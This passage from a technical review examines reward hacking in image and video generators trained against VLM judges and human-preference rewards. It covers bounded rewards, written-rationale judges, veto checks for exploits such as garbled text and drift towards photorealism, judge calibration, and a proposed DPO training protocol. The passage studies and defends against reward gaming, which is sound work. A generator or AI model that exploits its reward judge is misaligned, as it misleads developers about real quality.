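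$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6$$

Always picking the best of 16 pictures changes the distribution by at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. A limit loose enough to allow that much improvement would also let the flaw appear in half the pictures. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that optimizing less strongly against an unreliable reward does not fix the reward. They also consider updating the judge during training, but warn that the judge and the generator can settle on the same shortcuts unless human data keep correcting them.

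Developers can't use the judge's approval to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising while the generator exploits the judge. When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising. But in comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best checkpoint beat the original model only 50.7% of the time, and the win rate on following the prompt fell below 50% and kept falling.

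The measure used to decide when to stop training should therefore come from a source other than the judge, and it should cover what the judge might miss. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, aesthetic scores rose while measures of whether the picture matched the prompt fell, so a developer who tracked only another aesthetic score would have missed the problem.

In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained generators to show a particular attribute more strongly, such as an oil-painting style. They chose checkpoints with an evaluator that they never used as a reward. The evaluator scored finished pictures, whereas the reward model scored the generator's compressed internal versions of them. But the evaluator measured only the target attribute, so the chosen checkpoint could still be worse in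 other ways. Their main oil-painting model scored 10.1 on HPSv3, a measure of human preference, down from 10.8 before training.

### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward stops paying for improvement once an output is good enough. Weng and colleagues replace the raw reward R with

$$B(R) = -\eta \log\!\big(1 + e^{(T-R)/\eta}\big)$$

where T is the target level and η sets how gradually the reward levels off. Far below the target, one extra point of R adds almost one point to B. At the target it adds half a point, and at 2η above the target only 0.12. Real examples of the attribute supply both settings. T is the score that 75% of those examples fall below, and η is half the range covered by the middle half of their scores.

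They tested the method on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, with a Japanese animation style as the target. VBench and VideoScore2 are automatic measures of video quality, and the VBench average includes movement:

| Reward | Animation style | VBench average | VideoScore2 average | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 59.3 | 0.617 | 3.88 | 0.212 |
| Unbounded | 69.5 | 0.577 | 3.91 | 0.120 |
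| Bounded | 68.7 | 0.589 | 4.00 | 0.145 |

The bound slightly reduced the gain in style and cut the drop in VBench score by a little over a quarter. The videos still had less motion than before training. All of these results come from automatic evaluation, and the reward came from a model trained on labelled real videos, not from a VLM judge.

The training algorithm can undo the effect of a bound. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread within each group, which would enlarge the small differences that remain near the target. Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a number that stays fixed during each stage of training.

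Bounding is harder to apply to DPO because a pairwise verdict doesn't measure how good either picture is. The nearest equivalent is the IPO loss, which limits the gap within each pair, but some text models trained with it still over-optimised.

### Written reasons before a score

Another proposal changes the judge. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to write a critique before scoring a picture. They showed a larger VLM which picture people had preferred and had it explain the choice. They kept an explanation only if the larger VLM could use it to recover the choice without seeing the label, which was true of roughly 72% of them, and trained the smaller model on those.

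In online reinforcement learning, this judge produced better results than a general-purpose VLM four times its size, whose scores varied more between similar pictures. The researchers also show a generator whose pictures got worse as an ordinary reward rose, while pictures from a generator trained with their judge did not. They argue that a judge is harder to exploit if it has to justify each score. This is plausible but not well established, because the training on human preferences could explain much of the benefit. Written reasons can also be wrong, as Gemini's were for the near-identical reconstructions in VLIC.

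### Rubric rewards and the October 2026 experiments

Ban and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most detailed test of safeguards on a strong image generator. They used online reinforcement learning, so their results may not carry over to DPO.

Training started with three rewards. The first was the preference score learned from human votes. For the second, Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 prompts into checklists averaging 18 yes/no questions, and the VLM Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions for each picture. If a picture had no sign, for example, a question about the sign's spelling counted as failed. The third reward used a similar checklist to penalise unrequested additions, such as extra objects. It applied only to the 31% of prompts that a classifier had labelled strict, because additions may be appropriate when a prompt is loosely worded.

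The researchers then examined 205 failures of the best model from this stage and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text to pictures that should have had none, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a cartoon or storybook style. They wrote a separate check for each:

- Garbled text is visible in a single picture, so Qwen looked at each new picture and said whether it contained meaningless or needlessly repeated text.
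- Drift is easier to see by comparison, so Qwen saw the new picture beside one that the frozen base model had made from the same prompt, and said which was more photorealistic. It made the comparison in both orders. The check applied only where the prompt conflicted with photorealism.

A failed check acts as a veto on the preference reward. If z is that reward, measured relative to the average, and v is 1 when a check fails and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

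$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If a picture contains garbled text, the check caps its preference reward at 0, so a reward of 1.5 becomes 0 and a reward of −0.7 stays the same. Pictures that pass get no bonus, because a bonus would give the generator a new score to exploit, perhaps by avoiding text altogether.

The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original, according to two judges. A verdict that changed when the order of the two images was swapped counted as half a win.

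| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist of requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, and the checklist against additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| All three, with the exploit checks as a bonus | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| All three, with the exploit checks as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The veto clearly worked better than the bonus, but the model trained with it did not have a higher overall win rate than the model trained without exploit checks. The veto did seem to change the pictures as intended, since clean text accounted for 9% of that model's wins, compared with 3% without the veto. However, the model trained with the veto clearly lost to the original on 234 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 204 for the model without the checks.

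Because the two models had different strengths, the researchers averaged their weight changes. The combined model won 66.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.2% according to GPT-5.4. Gemini's figures are probably somewhat too high, because it had also been used to pick the best of five checkpoints in each run on the same prompts.

In blind human votes on Arena, the combined model gained 69 points, while the model without exploit checks gained 57. Each rating has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, so the 12-point difference could be chance.

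The preference model was built on Qwen3.6-27B, which also answered both checklists and ran both exploit checks. A flaw this VLM overlooks could therefore pass every part of the reward. The human votes make it likely that the overall gain was real, but they don't show whether smaller exploits remained. The exploit checks cover only the two exploits the researchers had already found, and each result comes from a single training run.

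A developer using DPO could apply the same checks to the winner of each pair and drop the pair if the winner fails. This is still a proposal, but it would keep the design one-sided, because a picture would not win merely by passing the checks.

### Calibrating the evaluation judge

The simplest way to avoid rewarding a generator for matching its judge's quirks is to evaluate it with a judge from another model family, as the furniture study did. Asaria and colleagues also kept the scoring code off-limits during development so that nobody could adjust the test to suit the model.

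The evaluation uses two calibration controls. One gives the evaluation judge pairs with a known gap in quality, such as an intact object and a damaged one. A judge that can't pick the better of the two isn't worth using. The other control compares two samples from the original model, before any extra training. The win rate should be near 50%, because both samples come from the same model.

Both controls require few resources, but they leave a lot unchecked. A judge may recognise a broken chair and still miss the much smaller change that training produces, so the known gaps should include small ones. The comparison of two original samples needs many pairs. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 5 percentage points either side of the estimate, and with eight it is far wider. In the furniture study, the best method appeared to win every time on two objects but won only half the time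 on eight.

A judge biased towards saturated colour could pass both controls, because two samples from the original model are about equally saturated on average. A third control could pair a picture with a copy that differs only in the suspected feature, as Huang and colleagues did when they added cues to image edits.

None of these controls tests for blind spots on pictures that a judge has selected. In the best-of-16 study, Bhatnagar had Idefics3-8B, a VLM from another family, judge the pictures from both human checks. In the two checks, it approved 32.2% and 35.7% of the selected pictures that people had called wrong, compared with 17.7% and 10.1% of the wrong pictures from the generator trained with reinforcement learning. Idefics3 also rejected more of the correct selected pictures, so its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. An evaluation judge's average can therefore be nearly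 right even when the judge is wrong about many individual pictures.

### Human review of what the judge selected

Exploits concentrate among the images the judge prefers, so people should review the winners of the training pairs and, later, the trained generator's highest-rated outputs. Mixing these with randomly chosen outputs and images from the original model, and hiding where each came from, keeps reviewers from looking for faults in only one group.

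The sample can be fairly small if the flaw is common. If 1% of winners have a flaw, reviewers who check 100 winners will miss it 37% of the time, and reviewers who check 300 will miss it 5% of the time. This assumes that they recognise the flaw when they see it. They may not if they judge only general appeal, so they also need specific questions about the prompt.

A developer can't use labels from this review directly in *DeDPO*'s correction, which requires a random sample of the training pairs. Doing both the review and the correction therefore means paying for two sets of labels.

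### A protocol for one training run

These steps are for a DPO run on images with a VLM judge. "Tested" means a study has measured the step's effect, not that the step reliably prevents exploitation. The full sequence is only a proposal.

| Step | Status |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Have people label about 100 random pairs from the current generator. Measure the judge's accuracy and how often a second judge shares its errors. | Tested on text judges; proposed for images |
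| 2. Judge every pair in both orders. Check a sample of the discarded pairs as well as the ones kept. | Tested, with benefits that depend on the judge |
| 3. Require agreement with a different kind of judge only if the human labels from step 1 show that this removes errors. | Tested for selecting images; proposed as a rule for DPO |
| 4. Drop pairs whose winner fails a check for a known exploit. | Proposed; tested only as a veto in online reinforcement learning |
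| 5. Have people review about 300 winners blind before training. | Proposed |
| 6. Add a supervised loss on the winners, and track the generator's error on them separately. | Tested on video with DPO |
| 7. Save checkpoints and choose one with a measure that the training judge doesn't supply. | Tested with reward-based training; proposed for DPO |
| 8. Calibrate an evaluation judge from another family on known gaps and on pairs from the original model, then compare the trained model with the original. | Tested in the furniture study, on very few objects |
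| 9. Have people compare the trained and original models blind, on random outputs and on the judge's favourites. | Tested for best-of-16 selection; proposed for DPO |
| 10. If reviewers find a new exploit, write a check for it, remove the affected pairs and train again from the original model. | Proposed |
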